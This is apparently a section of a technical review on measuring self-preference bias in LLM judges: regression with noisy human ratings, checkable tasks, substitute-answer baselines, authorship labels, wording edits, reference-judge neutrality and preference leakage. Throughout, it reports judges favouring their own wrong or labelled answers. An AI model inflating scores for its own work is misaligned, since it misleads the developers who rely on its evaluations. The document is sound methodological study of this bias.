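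Call an answer's true quality Q, and let the anchor be H = Q + noise. The *reliability* of the anchor, ρ, is the share of its variance that comes from true quality, among answers by the same author. Let the judge's score be βQ + γ for its own answers and βQ for other answers, and let A be the average quality advantage of the judge's own answers over the others. The bias then arises in three steps:

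1. The judge scores its own answers higher by βA + γ on average.
2. Noise flattens the slope. An answer with an unusually high human rating is often partly lucky, so the judge's score rises by less than β for each extra point of H. The regression estimates the slope as βρ.
3. Noise averages out over many answers, so the judge's own answers also have an average advantage of A on the anchor. The regression credits quality with only βρA of the difference in scores and assigns the rest to self-bias.

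The estimated self-bias is therefore:

(βA + γ) − βρA = γ + β × (1 − ρ) × A

The last term is spurious. With a sensitivity of 0.8, a reliability of 0.6 and an advantage of half a point, it is 0.8 × (1 − 0.6) × 0.5 = 0.16. A judge with no self-preference whose answers are half a point better than the rest will appear to favor itself by 0.16 points. If its answers are half a point worse, it will appear to mark itself down by 0.16 points, and a judge with equally weak answers and a real self-preference of 0.16 points would appear to have none.

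Simple subtraction errs the other way. The noise averages out when the developer subtracts mean human ratings from mean scores, but the subtraction assumes a sensitivity of 1. For a judge with no self-preference, a sensitivity of 0.8 and an anchor with a reliability of 0.6, the methods give:

| Quality advantage of the judge's own answers | Raw difference in scores | After subtracting the anchor | After the regression |
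|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | +0.40 | −0.10 | +0.16 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | −0.40 | +0.10 | −0.16 |

All three methods are right when the judge's answers are as good as the others', so a developer with a choice of rivals should pick some of about the same quality. When the advantage is large, it's worth reporting both adjustments. If they have the same sign, a sensitivity below 1 and a noisy anchor are unlikely to be the whole explanation. (Subtracting win rates, as the DBG score does, is less safe than subtracting ratings, because disagreement within the panel pulls its win rate toward 50%.)

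More prompts don't help, because they narrow the interval around the wrong value. More raters do. The usual formula for the reliability of an average of k raters, when a single rater has a reliability of r, is:

ρ = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

In *Play Favorites*, agreement between raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), averaged 0.28 over the six dimensions. If we use alpha as a rough stand-in for r, three raters together have a reliability of about 0.54. Reliability would be about 0.73 for helpfulness (alpha 0.47) and 0.35 for conciseness (alpha 0.15). With an alpha of 0.28, a reliability of 0.9 would require about 23 raters per answer.

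Spiliopoulou and colleagues point out that alpha can be low when nearly all the ratings are high, and that all three raters agreed 81% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that the raters were careful, but it doesn't show that their ratings make a good anchor. When nearly every answer gets top marks, raters can agree most of the time even though their ratings provide little information about which answers are better.

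Could noise explain the study's results? A developer can estimate the spurious part from the regression's own slope, which is βρ:

spurious self-bias = slope × (1 − ρ) / ρ × A

If the slope is 0.4, the reliability 0.54 and a strong author's advantage 0.03, the spurious part is about 0.01, half of the reported self-bias. The slope and the advantage are guesses, but they aren't extreme. The main results are also in the direction this error would produce, with positive estimates for two of the strongest models and a negative one for one of the weakest. The estimates fall slightly without the weakest models' answers, which also fits, since the remaining authors' advantage over their rivals would be smaller. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that variable human ratings can inflate their estimates.

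Some of the results don't fit. GPT-3.5 Turbo had a positive self-bias, although its answers were probably not among the stronger ones. Llama 3 8B's negative estimate comes mainly from faithfulness, where people saw little difference between the models, so A was close to zero and noise could add little. Most likely, some of the self-bias is real but its size is uncertain.

This uncertainty affects the study's recommendation to subtract a judge's estimated self-bias from its scores for its own answers. If 0.01 of a 0.02 estimate is spurious, the correction will take away points that the better author earned. Dividing the slope by the reliability before adjusting for quality would avoid this, but only if the developer knows the reliability fairly well.

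The developer can also use other judges, estimating how many extra points each gives the same author at a given human rating. Noise inflates these estimates too, so subtracting their average from the original judge's estimate removes most of the spurious part, along with any taste the judges share. If the other judges have a sensitivity of 0.7 instead of 0.8, only 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.02 of the spurious 0.16 remains.

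### Tasks with a correct answer

Correctness is a much less noisy measure of an answer's quality than an opinion. Chen, Wei and colleagues used tasks that a program can check: competition mathematics (MATH500), multiple-choice questions about factual knowledge (MMLU) and writing short programs (MBPP+). Eleven Llama, Gemma and Qwen models judged their own answers against those of seven fixed comparison models, ranging from Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and could declare a tie.

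The table gives the study's two rates for five of the judges, averaged over the seven rivals. Both rates cover only problems where one of the two answers was right and the other wrong. The deserved, or "legitimate", share is how often the judge was right when it picked its own answer, and the harmful rate is how often it picked its own answer when that answer was wrong.

| Judge | Mathematics: deserved / harmful | Knowledge: deserved / harmful | Code: deserved / harmful |
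|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 97.3% / 86.2% | 84.1% / 73.5% | 85.1% / 62.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.6% / 34.3% | 88.8% / 73.4% | 81.0% / 44.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93.5% / 56.9% | 69.4% / 63.6% | 77.2% / 47.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.9% / 56.5% | 67.2% / 47.6% | 59.5% / 41.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.1% / 29.5% | 61.2% / 48.1% | 48.5% / 65.4% |

The deserved share reflects the quality of a model's answers more than its judging. A judge that always picked its own answer would have a high deserved share if its answers were usually correct. Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B have almost the same deserved share on mathematics, but Qwen picked its own wrong answers two and a half times as often as Llama did.

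Chen, Wei and colleagues found that stronger models tend to have higher harmful rates, at least on mathematics and knowledge. But the 86.2% for Qwen2.5-72B is less reliable than it looks, because it averages very different results. Qwen picked its own wrong answer about half the time against GPT-4o (53.3%) and Mistral-Small (50.0%), and every time against each of the other five rivals. Those five, however, rarely solved a problem that Qwen had missed. The study's other figures imply that Mistral-7B did so on at most about four of the 500 problems, yet those few cases count as much in the average as all the problems that GPT-4o got right and Qwen got wrong.

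A harmful pick is an error in the judge's own favour, but self-preference may not be the cause. A model that got a problem wrong may find the same mistake convincing in anyone's answer. Roytburg and colleagues tested this possibility by substituting another model's wrong answers for the judge's own.

The effect of reasoning fits this explanation. When judges reasoned step by step before giving a verdict, the harmful rate on mathematics fell from 56.9% to 19.3% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 71.0% to 56.2% for Qwen2.5-32B, and from 34.3% to 21.2% for Llama-3.3-70B. The answers were the same in both conditions, so the change came from the judging. A judge that reasons has a second chance to solve the problem, which would help it reject a wrong answer no matter which model wrote it. On the knowledge questions, where reasoning helps less, Llama-3.1-8B's harmful rate fell only from 48.1% to 41.2%.

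The study also tested judges trained to reason longer, and their harmful rates on mathematics were mostly lower again. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's rate, for example, was 34.6%. But these models also wrote their own answers to the problems, so they made different mistakes from the models they are compared with, which could explain part of the improvement.

The main limit of checkable tasks is that they leave out matters of taste. When both answers are right, correctness doesn't determine which explanation is clearer, and the two rates ignore those pairs. Many uses of judges, such as comparing summaries or advice, consist almost entirely of such pairs. Chen, Wei and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to these uses, because the likely causes of self-preference are properties of the model and because even a persuasive essay contains facts to check. The evidence is mixed. Spiliopoulou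 and colleagues found the highest self-bias on logical correctness for several judges, which suggests that checkable tasks wouldn't understate it. *PRIMEAPE*, the multilingual benchmark mentioned earlier, found the opposite pattern.

### Human labels and control judges together

*PRIMEAPE* has human preferences on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. For each pair, an annotator chose the better answer, or a tie, on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. Twelve models then judged the same pairs in both orders. The study measured self-preference in twelve combinations of a judge and a related author. In two of these, the judge and the author were exactly the same model.

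Nine of the twelve combinations had positive estimates, between +5.2 and +11.0 percentage points. Averaged over all twelve, the effect was strongest on the two most subjective criteria, at +5.7 for overall quality and +5.3 for naturalness. It averaged about +4.4 for truthfulness, the criterion closest to a checkable task. It was weakest for safety, at +1.7, which may be because annotators saw no difference in safety on 94.6% of the pairs.

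| Judge | Author | Self-preference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | +10.0 | 8.4 to 11.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.3-70B | −3.2 | −5.6 to −1.1 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-4-0613 | +11.0 | 8.8 to 13.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4-0613 | −7.0 | −8.7 to −5.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +7.6 | 5.3 to 10.1 |

Only the first two rows show a model judging its own answers, and their effects are in opposite directions. The study is better evidence of family preference, but that also varies between judges. GPT-5 favoured GPT-4-0613's answers and GPT-4o-mini disfavoured them, although all three models come from OpenAI.

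Each estimate adjusts for both the human labels and six control judges. If J, H and C are the preferences of the tested judge, the humans and the controls, then:

self-preference = (J − H) − (C − H)

If all three preferences come from the same comparisons, H cancels, leaving J − C, the judge-specific remainder from earlier with six models as the reference. Noise in the human labels also cancels, which helps because only one annotator labelled each pair. But the human labels then no longer provide any check on quality.

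For example, suppose people prefer an author's answers 60% of the time, the tested judge also prefers them 60% of the time, and the controls do so 50% of the time. The estimate is (60 − 60) − (50 − 60) = +10, even though the judge's rate matches people's and only the controls' rate differs. *PRIMEAPE* describes positive values as meaning that a judge favours the related author more than both the humans and the controls do, but a positive value shows only that the judge favours the author more than the controls do. Publishing J − H and C − H separately would show whether the judge also favours the author more than humans do.

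The human labels can still help when judges fail to give usable verdicts. Phi-4-mini, one of the controls, gave a valid verdict in both orders on only 54.6% of its decisions. If the related author did unusually well on those pairs, Phi-4-mini's raw preference for that author would be too high. Subtracting the human preference for that author on the same pairs corrects for this.

The choice of controls has a smaller effect. Another control, Qwen2.5-7B, picked the same position in both orders on about half of its decisions, which count as an even split when averaged. If its other verdicts favoured a strong author 65% of the time, its overall figure would be about 57%, and including it among the six would lower their average by a little over one point. This would inflate the tested judge's apparent preference for that author by about one point, which is too little to explain estimates of +5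 to +11. However, three of the six controls are Qwen models, so a preference specific to that family would affect the result more.

The human labels also test whether a panel of models can replace people as the anchor. The five judges with the best overall results agreed with each other more than with the annotators (0.46 against 0.28 on Cohen's kappa, another measure of agreement beyond chance). On 8.9% of verdicts, all five agreed with each other but not with the annotator, and in most of those cases they preferred one answer where the annotator saw a tie. Using these five models as the gold panel would mean treating their verdict as the true quality in every such case. Some of the disagreements may come from annotator mistakes and others from a taste the models share, but with only one annotator per pair, the data can't separate the two.

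## Holding the judge fixed and changing the author or the label

A correct answer or a human rating can show that a judge picks its own wrong answers too often, but it doesn't show why. The judge may accept wrong answers to problems it can't solve, whoever wrote them. Adding a reference judge doesn't rule this out. If the reference judge can solve the problem, it will reject the wrong answer, and the gap between the two judges will look like self-preference even though it comes from a difference in ability.

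The alternative is to keep the same judge and either replace its own answer with another model's or change the cues that show who wrote the answer.

### Replacing the judge's answer with a comparable one

Roytburg and colleagues use a method they call outcome matching. They take questions where the judge's answer was worse than a rival's and, for each one, find substitute answers from other models that were also worse than the rival's. On a mathematics problem, for example, the rival's answer is right, and the judge's and the substitute are both wrong. On open-ended tasks, where no program can check the answers, other language models decide which answer is worse.

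The judge then compares its own answer with the rival's, and each substitute with the rival's. Let s(x, y) be the probability that the judge gives to choosing x over y, averaged over both orders. For each question:

excess = s(own answer, rival's answer) − s(substitute, rival's answer)

Suppose the judge gives its own wrong answer 60% and gives two substitutes 50% and 40%. The substitutes average 45%, so the excess is 15 points. If a question is hard to judge, the figure for the judge's own answer and the substitutes' average both rise, and the subtraction removes most of that effect. Roytburg and colleagues test whether the average excess is above zero by dividing it by its standard error, as in a paired t-test.

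They ran this comparison on nine datasets with 16 models, following the methods of four earlier studies of self-preference. They tested 37,448 pairs and report that only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeds the baseline set by the substitutes.

The table gives six of their results. The substitute column is the published rate for the judge's own answers minus the published excess.

| Judge and task | Own inferior answer | Substitute | Excess | Examples |
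|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, factual knowledge (MMLU) | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 | 58 |
| Gemma-2-9B, open-ended requests (AlpacaEval) | 43.5% | 20.6% | +22.9 | 324 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics (MATH500) | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, open-ended requests (AlpacaEval) | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 | 1,476 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics (MATH500) | 32.9% | 37.6% | −4.7 | 129 |
| GPT-4, news summaries (XSUM) | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 | 104 |

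Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers to mathematics problems 20 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. GPT-4 gave its own losing summaries 47.2% and other models' losing summaries 70.0%, so the 47.2% does not by itself show a strong self-preference.

### What the 10% figure means

The 10.4% figure doesn't by itself show that self-preference is tiny, because much of the fall comes from how the earlier studies set zero. They counted every vote for the judge's own inferior answer as self-preference, so only a judge that never cast such a vote would score zero. A judge that votes at random picks its own inferior answer half the time and scores 50%. It picks a substitute answer just as often, so its excess is zero and its self-preference appears to fall by 100%.

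Qwen2.5-0.5B is almost exactly this judge. Its votes were never distinguishable from coin flips, yet its rate went from 49.8% to an excess of −0.2 points, a fall of 100.4%. For Qwen2.5-72B on mathematics, the baseline reveals more bias than the raw rate does. The raw rate of 54.1% is only 4.1 points above a coin flip, but the judge favours its own wrong answers over other models' by 20 points.

The 10.4% is also an average of ratios. It matches the simple average of the percentage falls in 50 of the study's 54 comparisons, leaving out the four on news summaries. A comparison with 20 examples therefore counts as much as one with over 2,000, and negative results, which appear as falls of more than 100%, cancel positive ones. In percentage points, the judges in those 50 comparisons gave their own inferior answers 38.8% on average and the substitutes 34.0%. The 4.8-point difference is modest,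 but larger than most of the effects in the previous sections that remained after adjustment.

In a summary for general readers, Roytburg and colleagues write that the signature of self-preference is absent in 89.6% of reported instances. This does not mean that nine in ten judges are unbiased, since 28 of the 54 comparisons in their own results have a positive and statistically significant excess.

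The baseline also changes which judges look biased. Each judge in the next table compared its own answers to AlpacaEval requests with answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

| Judge | Own inferior answer | Substitute | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48.7% | 49.1% | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.8% | 32.5% | +3.3 |
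| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.9% | 15.7% | +9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3% | 10.4% | +11.9 |

The last column suggests that larger models have more self-preference. Larger judges are better at rejecting inferior answers in general, but they improve less at rejecting their own. On factual questions, the excess also rises steadily with size, from 2.8 points for Qwen2.5-3B to 19.3 for Qwen2.5-72B. Looking only at the first column, larger models seem to have less self-preference, as Chen, Wang and colleagues concluded from the same kind of data.

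Roytburg and colleagues also offer evidence that judges are equally unsure about their own answers and the substitutes. They measured uncertainty as entropy, which is highest when a judge gives both answers 50% and lowest when it is certain. Across experiments, the entropy for own answers and for substitutes correlated at 0.85. This is weak evidence against self-preference, because entropy doesn't depend on which answer the judge favours. If a judge gives its own wrong answer 70% in one comparison and a substitute 30% in the other, the entropy is the same in both, even though its own answer scored 40 points higher.

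### How well the substitutes match

Two answers can both lose to the same rival without being equally bad. A 32-billion-parameter model's answer may often lose narrowly to a 70-billion-parameter model's, while a substitute answer from a much smaller model loses by a lot. A fair judge would then give its own answer more credit than the substitute, which could produce some of the rise with size in the table above.

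Substitutes can also be better than the summaries they replace. The substitutes for GPT-4's summaries came from Llama-3.1-405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes-3-405B, all newer than GPT-4. If their losing summaries were better than GPT-4's, the excess of −22.8 is weak evidence of how GPT-4 treats its own work.

Roytburg and colleagues checked the matching by comparing each judge's overall win rate with the average win rate of its substitutes, and found a correlation of 0.85. This shows that the models have roughly similar ability on average, but not that their answers match on each question. They also ran a stricter check on the tasks with correct answers, keeping only the two substitutes closest to the judge in overall accuracy. The excess for Qwen2.5-32B fell from 11.6 points to 3.9, with a standard error of 3.9, and the excess for Qwen2.5-72B fell from 12.8 to 7.9. They describe the strategies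 as consistent, which is fair for the general direction, but the size of an individual judge's excess depends on the substitutes. Removing substitutes from the judge's own developer made little difference.

The samples are also small where the judges are strongest, because a strong model rarely gives a wrong answer that a rival gets right. Qwen2.5-72B had only 20 such examples on mathematics, and results for single rivals use even fewer. Llama-3.3-70B's excess on mathematics was +15.7 against Mistral-Small and −31.7 against Phi-3.5-Mini, a wide difference that its overall figure of −3.8 doesn't show.

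The examples in a large sample may not be independent. The set used from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test, has 2,086 questions, but two judges have more than 2,200 examples each. Some questions must therefore appear more than once, with different rivals, yet the t-test treats every example as independent. Resampling whole questions would give confidence intervals that account for this repetition.

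Reasoning lowered judges' harmful rates in the previous section, but it didn't always lower the excess over this baseline. If reasoning works by giving the judge a second chance to solve the problem, it should help with anyone's wrong answer, so it needn't reduce the excess. On mathematics, the excess was higher with reasoning for Qwen2.5-7B (from 9.4 to 18.9 points) and Qwen2.5-14B (from −2.8 to 18.4). A judge that works through a problem again may repeat its first mistake, which would make its own answer look right. On factual questions, the excess was lower with reasoning for all five judges tested. The conditions with and without reasoning cover different numbers of examples, so the comparison is rough.

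### Pairs of equal quality

Roytburg and colleagues compare answers that should lose, while *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* uses pairs of equally good answers. Twenty models answered 100 AlpacaEval requests, and two other models, GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini-2.5-Pro, scored every answer from zero to ten in steps of 0.25. Two answers count as equally good if their average scores differ by at most 0.25.

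Each judge compared its own answers with equally good ones, seeing each pair in both orders. The first rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picked its own answer both times. For the second rate, the judge compared pairs of other models' answers that scored about the same as its own. The experimenters designated one answer in each pair as the target and measured how often the judge picked it both times. Self-preference is the first rate minus the second.

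| Judge | Own answer picked both times | Target picked both times | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 0.8% | 10.5% | −9.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

Of the 20 models, LongCat-Flash-Chat had the highest estimate (95% interval +25.9 to +35.0) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest (−27.0 to −18.3). These intervals allow for the repeated use of each request. Eight models had significantly positive estimates and nine had significantly negative ones.

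Contrary to the study's claim, the subtraction doesn't remove general preferences for style and length, because the choice of target is arbitrary. Each pair enters the baseline twice, once with each answer as the target. If the judge picks the same answer in both orders, exactly one of those entries counts toward the baseline rate. That rate is therefore half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent, regardless of which answers it prefers. LongCat's rate of 43.4% means it was consistent on about 87% of the pairs.

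If a judge always picks the longer answer and its own answer is longer in 80% of its pairs, it will pick its own answer 80% of the time. Its baseline will be 50%, because each of the other models' answers is the target half the time. The difference is +30 points, about the same as LongCat's, even though the judge ignores authorship. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 may simply prefer some trait that its own answers lack.

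The baseline corrects for position bias. Llama-3.2-3B picked its own answer in both orders in only 0.7% of pairs, but the target rate was also 0.7%. It almost never gave the same verdict in both orders, so the low rate isn't evidence that it dislikes its own work. The method isolates a preference for the judge's own answers over answers with equal scores, which includes any general taste. Giving the same pairs to a reference judge would show how much of that taste the two judges share.

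Equal scores don't guarantee equal quality either. The two scoring models differed from each other by an average of 0.54 points, more than twice the allowed gap, and their scores correlated at 0.66. As with human ratings, noise in the scores preserves part of the better author's advantage. If the scores have a reliability of 0.8 and a judge's answers are one point better on average, they will still be about 0.2 points better among answers with equal scores.

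This probably isn't the main cause of the results, since the study found no clear relation between a model's average score and its self-preference. The estimates for the two extreme models also changed little when the allowed gap varied from zero to 0.75. Three human experts sorted 1,000 closely matched answers into groups of equal quality, and their grouping agreed with the scores on 79.8% of pairs.

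A separate test checked whether the judges could tell good answers from bad ones. Each judge saw 100 pairs of answers at least 2.5 points apart, and seven of the 20 judges picked the better answer less than 80% of the time. Setting such judges aside is sensible, but GLM-4.5-Air's result suggests there may be a fault in the test. It picked the better answer only 52% of the time, yet the baseline implies that it was consistent on 83% of the near-equal pairs, and a judge that consistently responds to small differences should notice large ones.

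### Changing the stated author

The judge was not told who wrote the answers in any of these comparisons. Chae and colleagues tested separately whether judges favour their own work when they aren't told who wrote it, and what happens when they are told.

In their first experiment, ten models picked story constraints from the same list of 200 sentences and then scored all the resulting sets. Because the sentences were shared, a judge could not recognise its own set by the phrasing. The choices still differed by model. A simple classifier that compared each set with the five most similar ones identified the right model 50.7% of the time, about five times the rate expected by chance.

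A regression that adjusted for strictness and quality removed most of the raw gaps described earlier, but only when it excluded Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, two judges that barely distinguished between sets. Self-preference averaged +0.003 points on the seven-point scale without them and +0.181 with all ten judges.

Two judges with raw gaps of only +0.04 and −0.08 could have this effect because the regression assumes that every judge responds to quality equally strongly. Suppose a judge gives every set about 5.5, and other judges score its own sets one point below average. The regression predicts that it will give its own sets about 4.5, so its score of 5.5 looks like a full point of self-preference, when the judge has only failed to score weak sets lower. This could have happened with both Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3.

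Self-preference can also vary between judges when its average is near zero. In a version of the regression that kept all ten judges and let self-preference vary by judge, the average was not significant on any of the four criteria, but the standard deviation across judges ranged from 0.41 to 0.63 points. Some judges may therefore favour their own sets while others mark theirs down, although differences in taste would also add to this variation.

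The second experiment added labels. For each judge, Chae and colleagues formed 40 pairs of sets that the judge had scored almost equally without labels. One set in each pair was by the judge and the other was by another model. The judge then scored each set six more times, three times labeled as "your own selection" and three times as the work of "another language model", so half of the labels were false.

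| Actual author | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The "own" label raised the average score by 0.43 points, and all ten judges gave higher scores under it. The set and the judge are the same in both conditions, so quality, taste and ability can't explain the change. Reputation can't explain it either, because the labels didn't name any model. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of stated authorship.

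The actual author made almost no difference, but this doesn't show that judges score their own work fairly. The pairs contained only sets that the judge had already scored about equally without labels, so the matching would have hidden any self-preference in those scores.

Chae and colleagues also compared the labelled scores with the earlier unlabelled ones. Six judges raised their scores under the "own" label and lowered them under the "other" label. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised them, GPT-5.5 only lowered them, and Llama 4 Maverick gave lower scores under both labels. This breakdown is less certain than the total effect because Chae and colleagues also used the unlabelled scores to select the pairs, so chance highs and lows in those scores could shift the baseline. Such a shift would not affect the difference between the two labels.

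The effect was smaller when the experiment used research proposals, which another model had rewritten in a uniform style. On a ten-point scale, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points and novelty by 0.24, but lowered feasibility by 0.12. A label can therefore change what a judge expects of a piece of work, as well as how generously the judge scores it.

These results don't measure self-preference when answers are unlabeled, as they usually are in benchmarks. They are more relevant when a model knows the text is its own, such as when it revises its own draft. They also don't conflict with the medical study described earlier, in which showing model names slightly reduced self-preference. A judge that sees a list of names must work out which one is its own, and the other models' reputations may also influence it.

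Chae and colleagues take the first experiment as evidence against the idea that judges favour text that looks familiar. This evidence is fairly weak because none of the models wrote the sentences in the sets. In *Who Judges Matters*, by contrast, the judges compared full answers and tended to favour those that were more predictable to them.

### Changing the wording

When an answer has no label, its wording can still suggest who wrote it. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2026) tested whether small changes in wording reduce self-preference. On QuALITY questions, each model read a long passage, picked one of four options and gave a short reason. They focused on pairs in which the judge's own option was wrong and the rival's was right, and kept only verdicts that stayed the same when the order of the two answers was swapped.

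A separate model replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. All five of the main judges then picked the correct rival answer more often, and they also became worse at identifying their own answer. Four additional judges showed the same pattern:

| Judge | Correct verdicts, before and after | Self-recognition, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.8%, 33.5% | 8.3%, 7.1% |
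| Kimi-K2 | 28.8%, 32.2% | 67.0%, 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.3%, 31.4% | 76.2%, 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6%, 63.9% | 46.2%, 42.8% |

The edit might have made the answer worse. To test this, Mahbub and Feng showed the same original and edited pairs to judges that had written neither answer. These judges' preferences changed much less than those of the judges evaluating their own work. This applies cross-judging to an edit, because the change in the outside judges' preferences estimates the edit's effect on quality. Human annotators also compared 500 answers before and after the edit, five per answer, and their choices showed no detectable difference in quality.

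The experiment is good evidence that wording contributes to self-preference, but weaker evidence that judges must recognise their own answers to favour them. Mistral-Small-24B improved the most, yet it seldom identified its own answers before the edit, and its recognition rate hardly changed afterwards. Replacing a word also makes a text less predictable to the model that wrote it, which could lower the score that model gives it even without recognition.

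When the edit was extended to pairs in which the judge's own answer was right, overall accuracy rose for six of the nine judges but fell by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 had one of the stronger tendencies to stick to its own wrong answers, so the edit reduced its correct votes for itself as well as its incorrect ones.

Mahbub and Feng had each judge paraphrase the rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. Self-recognition and harmful self-preference both increased, even though changing only two words helps.

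They attribute this to the judge relying on what the answers claimed once style no longer distinguished them. The judge had originally picked one of the four options and probably still rated it as correct, so it chose the answer that gave that option. It could identify its own answer in the same way. Rewriting that preserves an answer's meaning cannot remove this cause.

This is plausible, but the paraphrase differed from the synonym edit in more than strength, because it changed the rival's answer instead of the judge's. It could also have weakened the rival's argument, and the human check covered only the synonym edit. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both answers in the experiment by Chen, Wang and colleagues, the apparent self-preference fell. That rewriting removed each judge's style from the comparison instead of extending it to both answers, and the requests were open-ended, so the judges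 had less of a fixed opinion to rely on.

Mahbub and Feng then swapped the reasons so that style and agreement favored different options. Each judge saw its own wrong option with a reason written by the rival, and the rival's correct option with a reason written by the judge. When their own reasoning supported the correct option, the three stronger judges became more likely to pick it and the two weaker judges became less likely. The stronger judges may be responding to their own style, but they may also write more convincing reasons. Asking an outside judge to compare the same swapped answers would help separate these explanations.

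One check by Roytburg and colleagues comes close to separating agreement from authorship. They limited the substitutes to answers that reached the same wrong conclusion as the judge. The judge should agree with both answers equally, so any excess must come from the wording or the reasoning. Averaged over the three tasks with correct answers, the excess was close to zero or negative for eight of the 11 judges. Agreement with the conclusion does not fully explain the results for the other three, where the excess was +13.5 points for Llama-3.3-70B, +11.8 for Qwen2.5-32B and +7.9 for Qwen2.5-72B.

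## Checking whether the reference judge is neutral

A reference judge can be biased too. Cross-judging understates the tested judge's bias if the reference shares it, and overstates it if the reference has the opposite taste or judges poorly. A developer can't tell which of these has happened from the two judges' picks alone, so the reference has to be tested separately.

### How the reference's bias changes the split

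Suppose J wrote half of the answers in every pool, and those answers are good enough that a skilled, unbiased judge would have a selection effect of +0.10 toward them. J also has a bias of 0.20 toward its own answers, so D_J = +0.30. With a skilled, unbiased reference, D_R is +0.10 and the remainder is +0.20, which equals J's bias.

Now suppose R shares 40% of J's bias, or 0.08. D_R rises to +0.18 and the remainder falls to +0.12. That 0.08 is now counted as shared preference, where it is easy to mistake for merit. If R shared all of J's bias, the remainder would be zero. Agreement between the two judges therefore doesn't establish that their verdicts are objective, since both can be wrong about J's answers in the same way.

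The reference can also make J's bias look too large. Let q be the effect that quality alone would produce in a skilled judge, β the fraction of it that a given judge picks up, and b a judge's bias toward J's answers. Then:

D_J − D_R = (b_J − b_R) + (β_J − β_R) × q

J's bias is 0.20 in every row of this table, and J picks up all of q:

| Reference judge | D_R | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased and as skilled as J | +0.10 | +0.20 |
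| Shares 40% of J's bias | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Has a bias of 0.10 against J's answers | 0.00 | +0.30 |
| Unbiased, but picks up only 30% of the quality difference | +0.03 | +0.27 |

Real judges differ enough in skill to matter. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested judges on 400 pairs from RewardBench, a test set where the better answer is known. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 picked the better answer 92% of the time on average, while five small open-weight models did so 66% of the time. Suppose J is 92% accurate, R is 66% accurate, and both make their mistakes at random. If J's answer is better in 70 of 100 pairs, J will pick its own answer in about 67 and R will pick J's answer in about 56. The remainder is about +0.10, although neither judge is biased.

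Han and Kim provide a real example of both errors. For the 4,000 pairs of answers in their study, they compared each judge's scores with the votes of Chatbot Arena users, developer by developer. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored Google's systems 0.155 higher than the voters did, where a win counts as 1 and a tie as 0.5. Subtracting the other judges' figures for the same systems gives the remainder that each would have produced as the reference:

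| Reference for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Reference's lean toward Google's systems, relative to voters | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.126 | +0.029 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.091 | +0.064 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +0.081 | +0.074 |
| Human voters | 0 | +0.155 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −0.114 | +0.269 |

Flash-Lite's verdicts are the same in every row, but its measured preference for Google's systems almost disappears with Haiku as the reference and nearly doubles with Luna. Using Luna as the reference can also reverse a result. Opus scored Anthropic's systems 0.101 higher than the voters did, but Luna, an OpenAI model, scored them 0.245 higher, so the remainder for Opus would be −0.144. The voters aren't a perfect standard either, since each pair has a single vote that records what one user liked.

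### Training on another model's answers

Judges can come to share a bias through training data. Developers often train a model on answers written by another model. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a judge favours a model trained on the judge's answers.

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues used each set of answers to train a copy of Mistral-7B and a copy of Qwen-2.5-14B, so each of the three teachers had two students. The teachers then judged the students against each other on two sets of open-ended prompts, so no judge saw its own text.

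For each student in a pair, let W_own be the win rate it gets from its own teacher and W_other the win rate it gets from the other student's teacher. The leakage score is:

leakage = average over the two students of (W_own − W_other) / (W_own + W_other)

If each student wins 62% of the time with its own teacher as judge and 38% with the other teacher, the score is 24%.

| Teachers | Mistral students | Qwen students |
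|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

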